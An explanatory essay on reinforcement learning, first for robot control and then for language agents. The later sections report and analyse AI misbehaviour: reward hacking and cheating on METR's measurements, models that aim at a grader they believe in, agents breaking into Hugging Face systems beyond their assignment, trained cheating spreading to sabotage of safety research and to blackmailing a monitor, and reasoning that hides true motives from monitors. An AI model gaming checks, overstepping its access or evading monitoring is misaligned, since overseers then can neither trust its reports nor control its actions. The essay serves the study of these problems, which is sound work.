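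A familiar weakness of imitation, though, is that a small error puts the robot in a situation its human teachers never got into, where it is likely to make a larger one. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence addressed this with π*0.6, a model that learns from human demonstrations, from its own attempts, and from people who take over during an attempt to show it how to recover from a mistake.

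A value function learns from the recorded attempts to estimate how many steps remain before the task is done. Suppose it estimates 400 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those movements count as better than expected. If the estimate has fallen only to 380, they count as worse. The model trains on both kinds of movement, each labeled as better or worse. When the robot is in use, the model's input includes the "better" label, so it produces more movements like those.

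GRPO would suit this work badly because it compares repeated attempts from the same starting state, and nobody can crumple a shirt in exactly the same way each time. A learned value function is therefore more useful here than it usually is for language agents. Labelling the data also avoids the need to calculate the probability of each action. Policy-gradient methods require that probability, but it is hard to calculate for the kind of network that generates these smooth movements.

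Physical Intelligence tested the method on making espresso drinks, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These are the company's own results, and the team refined the model for one task at a time, but they are good evidence that shared training can work outside software. Pretraining and imitation gave the model the basic skill, and rewards for physical work then made it faster and more reliable.

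### Why fast movement still needs a separate controller

Response time matters more in robotics than in a puzzle game, because a robot can fall while the model is still computing its next move. A controller that sends 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each one. If a large model takes 100 milliseconds to respond, each command is based on an image that is five command intervals old. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, at 100 tokens per second, would add ten seconds.

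Developers get around part of this delay by having the model produce many commands at once. An earlier model from Physical Intelligence, π0, generates 50 at a time, enough for a second of movement on some robots. This works for folding a shirt, which stays where it is, but if a robot's foot slips, the remaining commands may be wrong. The robot can switch to a new sequence early, but only as fast as the model can generate one. Games also require quick responses, so DeepMind limits how much of the past SIMA 2 can see.

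Another solution is to run two networks at different speeds. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, described such a system, Helix, in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. A network with 80 million parameters turns its output into movements 200 times a second. Helix resembles SayCan, but its two parts exchange numbers instead of descriptions of skills, and both learned from human demonstrations. Needing a separate controller for speed is therefore not in itself a reason to train it with RL.

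In legged locomotion, the case for RL is stronger. A simulator can measure whether a robot moves at the requested speed without falling, and simulated falls damage no hardware. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots in parallel on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on a real robot. RL is also well suited to drone racing, where an agent called Swift, trained in simulation, beat human champions in 2023.

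The input to such a controller is mostly joint angles, speeds and a direction to move in, so adding text would help little. A language model can choose the direction, and may well replace older planning software for this task. Faster chips would also shorten the model's delay. But a person can't easily demonstrate what each of a robot's twelve leg motors should do just after the robot slips, so the controller still has to learn that by trial and error.

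## Do language agents trained on rewards behave like reinforcement-learning agents?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who forecast that language agents would lead, also expected them to be much safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL). They argued in 2023 that a language agent avoids three familiar problems of RL agents, largely because people give it its goal in words. Developers have since used rewards to train language models as agents, which may bring those problems back.

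### Three problems that words were meant to solve

An RL designer has to express the goal as a formula, and the formula may reward something other than the goal. The essay's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an RL agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. A language agent told "Try to win the race" would have no reason to circle the lagoon.

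Even with the right reward formula, an agent can learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an agent built on a language model would stop once it had enough keys, because language models encode what keys are for. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem, because nothing in its training had established whether color or shape mattered. A designer can tell a language agent which one matters.

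The last problem is opacity, because an RL agent's network outputs moves without reasons. A language agent's plan can be read and checked by a person or another program before the agent carries it out.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this matters. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's figures, which imply a roughly 10% chance that people catastrophically lose control of AI if human-level general AI arrives. Their adjustments lower the estimate to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on milder assumptions. The result therefore depends heavily on how completely words solve the three problems.

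### What changes when the model learns to act from rewards

The argument treats the language model as a source of common sense that the scaffold queries. It also covers a more advanced model, "GPT-10", that might develop goals of its own. The argument holds that such a model would have no information that its outputs were driving an agent, and so no incentive to mislead. Its weights would also stay fixed while the agent ran, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's readable memory.

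Neither reply applies to an agent trained with RL on long tasks. The model is trained inside the agent loop, and its weights change based on the results of its actions. Its goal is also now specified twice, in the prompt and in the program that sets the reward.

Suppose the prompt for the calendar repair asks for a proper fix, but the tests check only one date. A proper fix passes 20% of the time, while a shortcut that recognizes that date and returns the expected answer passes 90% of the time. If the model tries the shortcut in one attempt out of ten, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. On average, the shortcut earns 0.63 more than this and a proper fix earns 0.07 less, so training makes the shortcut more common, and the model may learn to ignore part of the request even if it understands it.

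### Three time horizons for one model

This kind of cheating is now frequent enough to interfere with measurements. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

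| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. A developer whose verifier missed the cheating would have rewarded those attempts as successes.

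The result shows that stating a goal in words doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't show that RL caused the cheating. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Agents with beliefs about their grader

The boat in CoastRunners circled because circling had earned points in training, and it had no concept of a score. A language model can also form beliefs about its grader, the program or model that scores it, and act on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved during one RL run, before any safety training.

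They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each version broke it.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
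|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was far more responsive than the early copy to what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's preferences also tended to rise during the run, while sensitivity to differences between other authorities changed comparatively little. This is some of the best available evidence that RL itself can change what a language agent pursues, because both copies come from the same run. The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and OpenAI did not release these copies as products.

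Training that directly rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat.

An incident in July 2026 showed similar behavior outside a designed experiment. Agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for around 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted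 solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check its work carefully.

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible in this sense. The agents had also read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. They were therefore working towards an imagined score, which the CoastRunners boat could not have done.

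However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the agents were not simply maximizing their own scores. Of the 100 agents, 21 gave helping their peers as a reason for joining. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. METR did not investigate how it arose in training.

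### When cheating spreads to other behavior

The boat misbehaved only within its game, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model's cheating can lead to much wider misbehavior. They used RL to train models on coding tasks, like those found in production training, that a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but they did not develop the broader misbehavior.

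In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the central experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat. Within 24 steps of GRPO, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. The models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average, clearly higher than before training. Runs where the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat.

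RL with sound tests therefore did little harm in this experiment, and the damage came from rewarding cheating. The model had probably already learned from text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, so rewarding cheating also strengthened other bad conduct. The inoculation prompt weakens that association. Words do affect a reward-trained agent, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, but part of the effect comes from how the prompt describes the behavior during training.

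The remedy doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same lesson before RL, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model learned to describe cheating favorably, but after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no remedy. They also cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

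Written rules against cheating don't reliably prevent it either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow five rules, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Without the rules, the same RL raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one test with impossible tasks. The models with the rules also learned to cheat on such tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. But on short writing tasks unlike those in the training, they still cheated less than the original model.

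### How far a readable plan can be trusted

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned most of what they know about the agents' motives by reading the agents' reasoning. AlphaGo's network produced no written reasoning for people to read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that language gives people a valuable view of an agent's plans, and RL has not removed that view.

But the reasons a model writes down may not be why it acts. In another of their experiments, Khursheed and colleagues used RL to reward harmful answers to requests in a certain form. By the end, when the models trained on the rules gave a harmful answer, 92% of the time they first argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without that training did so for 34% of its harmful answers. Training on rules seems to have taught the models to find exceptions as well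 as to obey. To a reader, their reasoning would appear to show concern for the rules even when they were about to break them.

The agents do not always state the reason for an action. On tests designed to bring out this behavior, the two copies of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of attempts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

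OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the result is harder to interpret if monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning. METR raised this concern in June. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, but warned that a sharp drop in visible misconduct in a later model could mean that the model had learned to avoid detection.

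### Rewards, text or prompts?

In most uses, language agents trained on rewards still do what people ask, and they take on a new goal when the request changes, unlike the coin-fetching RL agent in the chest game. The evidence of problems is mostly about how they decide that they have finished, especially when the task is impossible or the test is easy to pass without doing the task.

That trouble may also have sources other than RL. Jose and Stastny cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model became broadly harmful after imitating examples of insecure code, with no rewards. Jose and Stastny's own synthetic documents caused some misconduct in one test before RL began. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also received requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. A frozen model in the same position might have joined in.

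Separating these causes would take several copies of one pretrained model, each with different further training:

- The first copy gets none.
- The second imitates honest, successful attempts at a set of tasks.
- The third learns the same tasks by RL, with tests that the researchers have made as hard to fool as they can.
- The fourth also learns by RL, but with tests that it can easily fool.

Researchers would then run all four copies in the same scaffold on new tasks, some of them impossible, with prompts that forbid shortcuts, permit them or don't mention them. If the first copy already cheated as often as the others, the cause would be pretraining or the situation. If cheating rose in both RL copies but not in the imitator, that would suggest RL itself was the cause, while a rise in only the fourth copy would suggest faulty rewards were. Comparing the prompts would show how much the cheating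 depends on wording. Researchers could then use Højmark's invented documents to test whether a copy cheats out of habit or because of what it believes about the grader.

Researchers have made parts of this comparison. Jose and Stastny compared sound tests with faulty ones, but on a small set of problems and with hints about how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues followed a real OpenAI training run, but had no second run with better tests. No outsider has done either for the agents in the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular RL runs reinforced the behavior. Investigators would need training records and saved copies of the models, which the developers control.
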